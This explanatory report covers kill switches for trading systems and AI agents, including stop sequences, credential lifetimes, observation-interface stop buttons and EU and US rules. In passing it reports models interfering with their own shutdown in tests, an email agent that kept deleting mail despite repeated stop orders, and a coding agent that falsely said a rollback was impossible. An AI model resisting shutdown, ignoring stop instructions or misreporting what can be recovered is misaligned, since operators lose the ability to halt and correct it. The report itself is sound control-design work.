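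The fault began with old code. SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, and until 2003 Knight used a function called Power Peg for part of this work. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test Power Peg again. Power Peg stayed on the servers, where a particular flag in an order could still activate it.

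In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the old flag. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the code, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system at Knight began sending emails to a group of staff. The 97 emails named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The firm therefore had an accurate, real-time record of the fault but no threshold that required anyone to act on it.

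When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the code kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's software detected that they were complete but didn't send this information to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74.

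Senior staff saw the positions building up soon after the opening. The positions appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool, PMON, didn't display limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The limit wasn't connected to the router. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, so only an automatic block could have enforced the limit.

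Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, which made things worse. If the staff had stopped the router first, their mistaken diagnosis would have cost far less. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

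Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router within five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. The true saving might have been larger, since the failed repair increased the number of faulty servers. But even $51 million may have been more than Knight could tolerate. To keep the loss under $10 million, Knight would have had to stop the router in less than a minute, which is too short for a person to understand the problem and act.

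### What the trading rules require

The SEC adopted the main American rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure. The rule requires controls that prevent a broker from sending erroneous orders or exceeding preset credit and capital limits. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

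Knight had concluded that it complied with the rule. Its staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed only the problems that had caused that loss and did not review its controls more widely. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

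The European Union later set more specific requirements. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The European Commission set 3 January 2018 as the date from which firms had to follow it. Four of its provisions bear directly on response time:

| Provision | What a trading firm must do |
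|---|---|
| Article 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue |
| Article 15(3) | Disable a trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Article 16(4) | Test its contact procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours |
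| Article 16(5) | Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and act on them as soon as possible |

The five-second limit covers only the alert. RTS 6 sets no time limit for the human response that follows, so a firm still has to calculate its own. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds. Cancelling orders can't undo completed trades, and it would achieve little if a faulty router kept sending new orders. For that reason, Article 14 separately requires firms to plan for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system where appropriate. The automatic limit in Article 15(3) comes closest to what Knight lacked, because it applies even if nobody is watching.

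In 2024, EU supervisors checked how well firms apply controls to orders before they reach the market. The check followed the crash in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's mistaken basket caused in 2022. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reports that most firms had such controls but their practices were often inconsistent and "not always robust". It doesn't give the number of firms that fell short, and its guidance isn't binding.

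The guidance addresses both Citigroup's problem and Knight's. Traders should not be able to override a hard block on their own, even by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. A firm should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop can't exceed it. Power Peg lost this check in 2005. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

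ESMA also expects someone independent of the trader to monitor trading, and doubts that an IT department has the authority and tools to do this. At Knight, mainly technology staff tried to fix the router, and they had no instructions on when to disconnect it.

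## How a kill switch stops a system safely

Once an employee decides to stop the refund agent, or a timer runs out, the stop must take effect within the minute the shop allowed. Factories have used emergency stops for much longer than software companies have, and most of their rules also apply to software.

### The machine emergency stop

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. iTeh's *Safety of machinery* summarises its 2015 edition. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The stop must also latch, staying in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine. Otherwise, a worker clearing a jam could lose a hand when a colleague released the button.

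A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough equivalent in software:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts power to the motors at once | The shop ends the agent's program and its connections at once |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then cut the power | The gateway refuses new refunds and lets those under way finish, then the shop revokes the agent's access |
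| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest but leave the power on | The agent pauses, with its program running and its credentials still valid |

An emergency stop must cut a machine's power, either immediately (category 0) or once the machine has stopped (category 1), because a machine that still has power could move again if its controls are faulty. Similarly, a paused agent that still has valid credentials could start making payments again because of a bug.

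A Category 0 stop isn't always the safest, because a saw blade that loses power may keep spinning when a powered motor could have braked it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, gives the example of escalators. In an ordinary stop, the escalator slows gradually so that riders don't fall forward. The emergency button stops it immediately, which can injure riders even if nobody was in danger beforehand.

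Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that safety rules treat the emergency stop button as a "complementary protective measure", a backup to guards and other safeguards. The refund shop likewise needs its limits on each refund and on the hourly total, because a kill switch does nothing until someone or something triggers it.

### The software stop sequence

Cutting the power stops most machines, but an AI agent can act through several routes at once. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Several companies usually control these parts, and stopping one part leaves work running elsewhere. For instance, if the model's provider stops it from answering, the agent's program can still carry out instructions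 it has already received.

The shop therefore needs a sequence of steps. The times below are targets that it might set for itself.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new actions at the gateway | Every new refund that goes through the gateway | Refunds already sent, and any route around the gateway | Under a second |
| Revoke credentials | New payments and log-ins by other routes | Jobs that services have already accepted, and tokens they check only for an expiry time | Seconds, or until the token expires |
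| Cancel queued work | Refunds and scheduled tasks waiting in the shop's own queues | Jobs waiting at other companies | Under a minute |
| End processes and sub-agents | The agent's program and the helper agents it started | Helpers that nobody listed, and programs that restart automatically | Ten seconds, then by force |
| Isolate the network | Traffic from the agent's machines | Work on other machines | Seconds |
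| Verify that actions have ceased | Nothing, because this step only checks the others | Anything the check doesn't cover | At least five minutes |

The gateway comes first because it is fast and controls the money. The shop can then start the next three steps right away, without waiting for each to finish. It should isolate the network later because it may need the network to cancel jobs. It should keep the connection to the independent log open throughout. Perez warns that even cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the records investigators need.

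The block at the gateway must latch too. If the shop stores it only in the agent's memory, an automatic restart will clear it. Resetting the block also shouldn't release all the waiting refunds at once. After an eight-hour stop, about 480 legitimate refunds could be in the queue, and paying them together would trigger the rule of seven refunds in a minute.

### Why "cancelled" may not mean stopped

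Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit that includes functions for pausing and cancelling a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In at least one test of each framework, an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Whether cancelling worked depended on technical details that an employee pressing a button would not see. In three frameworks, it worked for a tool written in one style but failed when the same tool ran on a separate thread.

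Pausing had a similar weakness. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, a second action in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. If the second action was a refund, a rejection came too late to stop it.

Khan's very small test programs, which used no AI models, show that these failures can happen but not how often. When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the weakness didn't appear. The risk to a shop therefore depends on how its agent combines actions.

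Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework, much like the shop's gateway. In the tests, it blocked every failure and added about a millisecond to each write. The gate protects the system only if every action has to pass through it. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so a trial by someone else would be stronger evidence.

Work can continue even after a system accurately reports that a task was cancelled, its token revoked and its program closed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that puts a message in a queue before it is stopped. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and completes the action. Checking that every queue is empty may miss a message that is moving between two queues. In the paper's small set of simulated tests, cancellation alone let a scheduled action through, while a block at the point where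 the action takes effect stopped it.

To verify the stop, the shop can match every refund the gateway approved with a result from the payment company and watch for new refunds. If the agent were still working normally, five minutes without a refund would happen by chance only 0.7% of the time (*e*⁻⁵). The shop must also check its list of scheduled tasks, because watching for five minutes would not detect a task scheduled for midnight.

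Zhu and Wang allow three answers to whether a task has stopped: yes, no and unknown. If a service doesn't reply, the answer is unknown, no matter how long the operator has waited. The shop should use the same three answers and keep the agent blocked until the answer is yes.

### Credential lifetime

Software often identifies itself with a token, a digital key that expires after a set time. Suppose the refund agent has its own 15-minute token for the payment company, which checks only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. An employee can block the gateway within a minute, but the agent can still pay customers directly until the token expires.

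In the shop's plan for the fast fault, six and a half minutes pass before the stop begins. If the agent received a new token just before then, the fault could continue for the 15 minutes until it expired, and refunds already under way would take another 30 seconds. The fault would then last 22 minutes and cost the shop €22,000. To stay within the ten-minute budget, the token could last at most three minutes.

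*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens of about five minutes as one option. With these, the shop could still lose €12,000. A three-minute token would meet the limit, but the agent would have to renew it 480 times a day, and a fault in the renewal service would soon halt legitimate refunds.

Alternatively, the payment company can check with a central service before each payment that the token is still valid. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but every payment takes a little longer and depends on that service. The shop must also revoke any tokens the agent created using its own token, because these may remain valid after the original is revoked.

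The simplest solution for the shop is to give the payment credential only to the gateway. The agent can then propose refunds but cannot issue them itself, so it matters much less how long its own tokens last.

### Why the switch must not ask the system to stop

An employee could type "stop issuing refunds" into the agent's chat window. This might work, but it relies on the program that has just gone wrong. An agent stuck in a loop may not read the message until the loop ends. It might also take the message to cover only the current customer.

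If an agent stops on request, anyone who can message it can also stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. The shop's kill switch should check who is using it without involving the agent.

In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this in several of them. Since instructions don't work reliably for every model, the kill switch has to work even if the model doesn't follow them.

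A kill switch can stop an automated system because the model only produces output, and an ordinary program turns that output into a payment or an email. As Perez points out, people can block that program by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. TechTarget similarly advises companies to build and maintain the switch outside the agent's own reasoning and prompts.

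A request to stop can still be useful as the first part of a category 1 stop. The shop could give the agent ten seconds to save its notes on the current customer, then end the program by force. The gateway would refuse new refunds from the start, so an agent that ignored the request could keep running for those ten seconds but couldn't pay anyone.

### How much to stop

ISO 13850 requires each emergency stop to have a defined span of control, so that workers know whether a button stops one machine or the whole line. A software kill switch also needs to make clear what it stops.

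| Scope | What the shop stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One action type | All refunds, while the agent keeps answering questions | The agent may cause similar harm another way, for instance with store credit |
| One task | One customer's case and everything it started | Other cases may have the same fault |
| One agent | Everything that this agent does | Other copies of the agent continue |
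| Whole fleet | Every agent the shop runs | All honest work stops too |

A stop can be large even if it covers only one type of action. In November 2026, California banned the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

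An owner can stop part of a system only if they have prepared for it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no way to sort users by nationality. Stopping a single task can be hard for a similar reason. If two tasks share a helper agent, shutting down the helper ends both, but leaving it running may let the stopped task continue. Zhu and Wang propose letting the helper continue only work that has separate, current permission.

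When employees can't tell how far a fault extends, the shop should choose the wider stop, because late refunds do little harm. At Knight Capital, stopping only the server that was faulty at first would have been enough, but staff didn't know which one it was. A robotaxi company faces a harder choice, since stopping its whole fleet could leave hundreds of cars stopped on the road.

### Buttons, automatic trips and dead-man's switches

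A button relies on a person to notice the problem and decide to act. An automatic trip, such as the shop's cutoff at 30 refunds in a minute, is much faster, but it fails if the measurements stop arriving.

A dead-man's switch like Airbnb's covers that case if it stops the system, instead of raising an alarm, when the "continue" signal is missing. Perez quotes an 1898 railway rule book that applied the same principle: if a train set off a small explosive warning on the track and no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Researchers have proposed a version for AI chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their permission to run.

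At the shop, the monitoring system could send the gateway a signal every 20 seconds, and the gateway could block refunds after three missing signals in a row. Refunds by the agent would then stop within a minute of the monitoring going down. If 1% of signals were lost at random, stopping at the first missing signal would cause about 43 false stops a day, while waiting for three in a row would cause about one every eight months. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so false stops would probably be more frequent than this.

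The monitoring system should send the gateway each "continue" signal only after checking that new log entries are arriving and that the alert rules are running. A simple timer that sent the signal every 20 seconds would show only that the timer and the network were working. The agent should never be able to send the signal.

### When stopping does harm

The most serious objection to kill switches is that a sudden stop can cause harm that continuing would have avoided. In the kettle refund, if the shop shuts everything down after the payment company has sent the money but before the order record changes, the order still appears unrefunded. When the agent restarts, it may refund the customer a second time.

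Khan found a version of this problem in LangGraph. After a pause, the framework restarted the interrupted step from the beginning, repeating any action the step had already completed. The shop can prevent double payments by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment company refuse repeats. The shop should also let refunds already sent to the payment company finish before it closes the connection.

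Stopped vehicles are a bigger problem because other people need the road. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sent remote staff a request for confirmation and waited for the answer before proceeding.

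According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, totaling at least 53 hours. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other vehicles. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and by congestion that other drivers created. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves.

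Each car's wait worked much like a dead-man's switch, since the car stayed where it was until it received a "continue". That rule is sensible for one uncertain car at one junction, but the power cut affected hundreds of cars that all depended on the same remote staff. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire.

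Waymo's eventual fleet-wide stop was much better designed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power. The alert might have led to an earlier stop, because almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

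After a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the idling cars had drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours. Nobody had used a kill switch, but the case shows that a stationary vehicle can become less able to move out of the way the longer it waits.

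### Choosing a safe state

These cases are a good reason to plan what a system should do once stopped, but they don't justify leaving out the switch. The safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm, depends on the task.

| Task | Risk of stopping at once | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | A payment without a matching order record | Finish refunds already sent and hold the rest |
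| Driving in city traffic | A blocked junction or lane | Park out of the traffic, with enough charge to leave |
| Running a train between stations | Passengers trapped in a tunnel | Continue to the next platform, if the train can |
| Running a chemical reaction | A release of heat, pressure or toxic gas | Shut down the equipment in a fixed order |
| Flying an aircraft | A crash | Land, then stay on the ground |

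Perez describes how regulators have dealt with stopping trains, chemical plants and aircraft safely. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In chemical plants, trained operators and automatic systems follow a shutdown sequence that engineers worked out in advance. When the US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the order let aircraft already in the air land as planned.

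An owner can choose a safe state by comparing the harm from continuing with the harm from each way of stopping. If the refund shop pauses its agent for an hour, about 60 customers wait longer for their money. In that hour, the fast fault would cost €60,000 and even the slow one would cost €3,000, so pausing is clearly better. A car halfway across a junction should usually clear it before stopping, unless someone is in the way or the steering has failed.

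The owner must also check what the system needs to stay in its safe state. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and switched it off. This removed the fire hazard but also cut off the air supply to the brakes. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

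The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function that halts them "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define the term. Owners of AI agents should therefore write down a safe state for each kind of task and include it in tests of the kill switch.

### Undoing past actions

A kill switch prevents further actions but can't reverse completed ones. It can't unsend an email, for example, and a customer may have spent a mistaken refund by the time the shop notices. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude rollback from what their method certifies, and Perez notes that stopping an agent at any of the six places doesn't undo its completed effects.

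The repair has to come after the stop, because employees must first work out which refunds to reverse. If the fast fault runs for eight minutes, the agent pays about 160 wrongful refunds and eight valid ones. Reversing them all would take money from eight customers who were entitled to it.

Employees can use the independent log to tell them apart. They can match each payment with its order and the warehouse's record of returned goods, then look for anything else the agent changed, such as reopened orders. They shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what can be recovered, since Replit's coding agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. They also need the agent's records to survive the stop. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate "suspended" and "retired" states for an agent's identity, so that withdrawing its access doesn't delete its history.

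Each correction is a new action and can go wrong too. A program that recovers 160 payments could charge the wrong customers or run twice. The shop should send its corrections through the gateway, with their own log entries and limits, and have a person check the first few before the rest go out.

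## Stopping a system from the observation interface

Observability-first design requires that people can stop a system from the place where they watch it. Companies usually keep the stop button in the control interface, next to the settings and credentials, so an employee who can see wrongful refunds on a screen may be unable to stop them. If the night employee at the refund shop has to spend ten minutes getting the console password from a manager by phone, the fast fault lasts 18 minutes instead of eight and costs €18,000.

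### Watching without a way to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. Yue could read the agent's commands on her phone as it ran them. She asked it what was going on, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it until she had killed every process on that computer.

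Yue blames compaction, in which an agent's program condenses the older parts of a long conversation to make room for more. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction. This would explain why the agent started deleting emails. Her stop messages failed because only the agent could act on them. A button on her phone that cut off the agent's access to the mail account would have worked regardless of what compaction had removed.

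Some traders have a phone tool closer to this. *Getting Started*, a guide from the futures exchange operator CME Group, describes a web application that lets traders watch the market and cancel orders they entered earlier.

### Two readings of the requirement

"People can stop the system from the observation interface" could mean that anyone allowed to watch the agent can also stop it, without an operator's password or console. It could also mean that the switch can be reached only from that interface, so that neither the agent nor its operating tools can disable it.

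| | Watching is enough | The switch is reachable only from there |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Delay while someone looks for an operator | The agent, or an intruder with operating credentials, disabling the switch |
| What it leaves open | Someone with the control interface may still remove the button | Only a few watchers may have permission to press it |
| Main cost | More people can stop the system by mistake or out of malice | Nobody can stop the system if the observation interface fails |

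The shop needs a stop button that anyone with access to the observation interface can press and that nobody can disable from the control interface. If the button is a setting in the control interface, an intruder with the manager's password can disable it before making wrongful refunds. The night employee would still have to phone the manager if only the manager were allowed to press it.

If the second reading were taken literally, the manager could not stop the agent from the console, and the timer could not pause refunds when nobody answers an alert. Neither restriction makes the shop safer. The useful part of the rule is that nobody can disable or reset the switch from the control interface. The shop can follow that part and still have backup controls, as long as they can only stop the agent.

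### A backup that doesn't fail with the main route

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went down around the world from late morning, US Eastern time, until the evening. A command during routine maintenance had disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Communications of the ACM relays reports that employees couldn't log in to their internal tools and engineers couldn't get into the data centres to fix the fault, because access depended on the network that had failed.

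Facebook had a separate network for emergencies, but it failed too, according to TechTarget. The networking consultant Terry Slattery told the outlet that an emergency route should avoid shared points of failure such as DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Sign-in services are another common shared point of failure. A second button on the refund shop's website would be a poor backup because it would probably need the same network and login.

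As a backup, CME customers can phone its command centre and have staff cancel their orders. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* asks customers to set up two-factor sign-in beforehand and recommends a test call at a quiet time. Staff confirm each request before acting on it, then check that the cancellation is complete. The refund shop could similarly arrange for the payment company to block refunds from the shop's account when a registered employee calls. This would work without the agent, the gateway or the shop's own network.

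### A one-way view with a single command back

The shop can add a stop button without turning its observation interface into a second control interface. The design has five steps:

1. The log sends copies of its entries to the observation interface over a one-way link.
2. An employee sees a problem, presses "stop" and chooses one of a few preset scopes, such as all refunds or the whole agent.
3. The interface sends a signed message to the gateway over a separate connection. The message contains the scope, the employee's identity, the time and a serial number.
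4. The gateway checks the signature and the serial number, then blocks the actions in that scope. It discards any message that isn't a valid stop.
5. The gateway records the stop in the log, and the new entry appears on the employee's screen through the one-way link.

The stop command needs its own path because the log link would no longer be one-way if it also carried commands back. A separate path also keeps the command from getting stuck behind a flood of log entries during a fault. The serial number prevents an intruder from resending a recorded stop message after the shop has restarted the agent. If the confirmation doesn't appear within, say, ten seconds, the employee should use the backup without waiting to find out why.

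This design also limits the damage from a compromised observation interface. The interface displays text from outsiders, such as customers' messages, so an attacker could send text that exploits a bug in the display program and take over the interface. The attacker could then hide a fault from the employee or halt refunds, but couldn't pay anyone, raise the €200 limit or restart the agent, because the gateway doesn't accept those commands from the interface.

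CME Group's FirmSoft combines a view of a trading firm's orders with a narrow command to cancel them. *FirmSoft User Administration* describes one role that can only look up orders and another that can also cancel them. Because the tool belongs to the exchange, a firm's risk staff can use it when the firm's own trading software has failed, and CME Group's *Get Started with FirmSoft* recommends it for that situation. It is available whenever the ordinary markets are open, and a second version covers markets that trade at weekends.

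CME also has a tool called Kill Switch, which blocks new orders and cancels existing ones. CME Group's *Kill Switch* says the tool blocks new orders in less than a second, though cancellations may take longer. The tool leaves mass quotes in place, which are batches of prices that a firm offers all at once, and it doesn't cancel waiting orders in the last 30 seconds before a market opens. FirmSoft can cancel mass quotes. Risk staff who know only one of these tools could wrongly believe they had withdrawn everything.

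### Why restarting takes more than stopping

One person should be able to stop the refund agent on suspicion alone, but restarting it should require someone to find the cause and a second person to approve. The rules differ because an unnecessary stop costs the shop about €200, while restarting during the fast fault costs €1,000 a minute.

Requiring two people to agree on a stop would also make the shop miss more faults. Suppose three employees are watching, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a fault in time. If any one of them can stop the agent, the chance that someone stops it in time is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. If two have to agree, the chance falls to 78.4%. Requiring a second person's approval does make restarts safer. If each reviewer wrongly approves an unsafe restart one time in ten, two reviewers who judge separately will both approve it one time in a hundred. The benefit mostly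 disappears if the second reviewer trusts the first.

An observer who stops the system shouldn't be able to release the stop from the same screen, because an impatient colleague or an intruder with that login could then undo it. The system should be restarted from the control interface, and the gateway should enforce an extra condition so that one operator's password isn't enough.

If nobody finds the cause, the shop could restart the agent with fewer permissions, so that it only proposes refunds and employees pay them, as in the trial period. This would keep customers from waiting indefinitely and give the shop new records to search for the fault.

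Toyota's assembly plants have used a similar asymmetry for decades. A worker who notices a defect pulls the andon cord, which can stop the line but can't speed it up or change what it builds. A lit board then shows which workstation needs help. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that station, then halts unless the team leader has solved the problem and cancelled the stop. The shop's timer works the same way.

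Exchanges differ in how strictly they separate the decision to stop trading from the decision to resume it. Under Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, a trading firm can stop its own orders through a web portal or a program, but only the exchange's trade desk can reset the switch. The block also ends when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment, so a firm that hadn't fixed its software by then would have to stop its orders again. At CME, a stop stays in force until someone lifts it, but according to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, an administrator at a trading firm can lift a stop that a colleague imposed. Neither exchange's rules require two approvals, though a firm could add that requirement.

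### Mistaken and malicious stops

Wider access will lead to more unnecessary stops. Suppose wider access lets the shop end one fast fault a year ten minutes sooner, which saves €10,000. If each mistaken stop costs €200, that saving covers 50 of them a year. If each person with access makes one such mistake every two years, the shop breaks even at 100 people, far more than a support staff of a dozen. A mistaken stop by a robotaxi company can block a street, so the same calculation would support giving access to far fewer people or letting each person stop much less of the system.

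Malicious stops are harder to count. A competitor or a resentful former employee with a stolen login could halt refunds repeatedly, and each new login is another target for theft. Strong sign-in reduces this risk, but it must be set up before an emergency. An employee who must register a phone or request a code at 3 a.m. will lose minutes, and the sign-in service may be down. A hardware key kept at the desk and checked at the gateway would avoid both problems.

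The shop can also limit what each person may stop. The night employee needs to be able to stop refunds, but not the shop's website. FirmSoft lets administrators restrict a user to certain accounts or connections, but leaving the account field blank gives the user access to every account available to the firm. A hurried administrator could easily grant more access than intended, so a safer design would treat a blank field as no access.

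Every stop should create a log entry naming the person who made it. If one login causes several unexplained stops, a manager can call its owner and withdraw the login if necessary. The gateway shouldn't automatically ignore stops from a busy login, because a real fault can also make someone press the button several times. Quick recovery is the most general protection, because an attacker gains little from stopping the agent if the shop can check it and resume within 15 minutes.

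### When people hesitate to press

The opposite problem occurs when an employee sees the fault and can stop the agent but doesn't. Stopping it causes an immediate, visible delay, and the employee may expect a manager to ask why customers had to wait. Letting it run feels safer because the loss is still uncertain and may turn out to be someone else's responsibility.

Staff therefore need to be given the authority to stop a system before an emergency begins. The shop's written rule could let any support employee pause refunds without asking anyone when the count reaches 15 in five minutes, or when they see refunds they can't explain. Knight Capital's staff had no such instruction.

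A written rule will not help much if managers punish people for following it, and their reaction to the first mistaken stop will probably influence staff more than the rule does. When General Motors and Toyota reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture in 1984, many of the workers had worked there before, under a rule never to stop the line. Toyota had to teach them that pulling the cord to stop it was part of the job. The shop can likewise treat the €200 cost of a mistaken stop as an operating expense, review whether the screen or the alert misled the employee, and keep discipline for deliberate misuse.

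### Who outside the company should hold a switch

A company that earns money from a system has a reason to keep it running. Futures markets partly solve this by also giving a kill switch to the clearing firm, which has to pay for a trading firm's trades if the trading firm can't. CME's Kill Switch has separate levels for the trading firm and the clearing firm, and CME itself can also impose a stop. The trading firm can see the clearing firm's stop but can't lift it. If both firms have blocked the same connection, both must release it before trading resumes.

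This works well because the clearing firm has money at stake, sees the orders itself and can stop only the business it guarantees. At the refund shop, the payment company is best placed to do this because it already sees every payment and can block refunds without affecting the rest of the shop. It might block legitimate refunds to protect itself, so the contract should specify when it may block them and how the shop can get the block lifted.

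### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires a stop function for high-risk AI systems but gives little guidance on where to put it. Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard its output, intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

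The article doesn't require the button to be separate from the operating tools, and it gives no switch to anyone outside the companies that build and use the system. A provider could comply by putting the button in an administrator's console, as long as the overseer has access to that console. Article 26 helps address hesitation by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

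For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. One overseer can still stop the system alone.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the U.S. federal government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

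| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems | Those whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Which companies | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What companies must be able to do | Stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down |
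| What counts as an incident | Resisting shutdown, hiding from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage |
| What Homeland Security could order | Action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.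 If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

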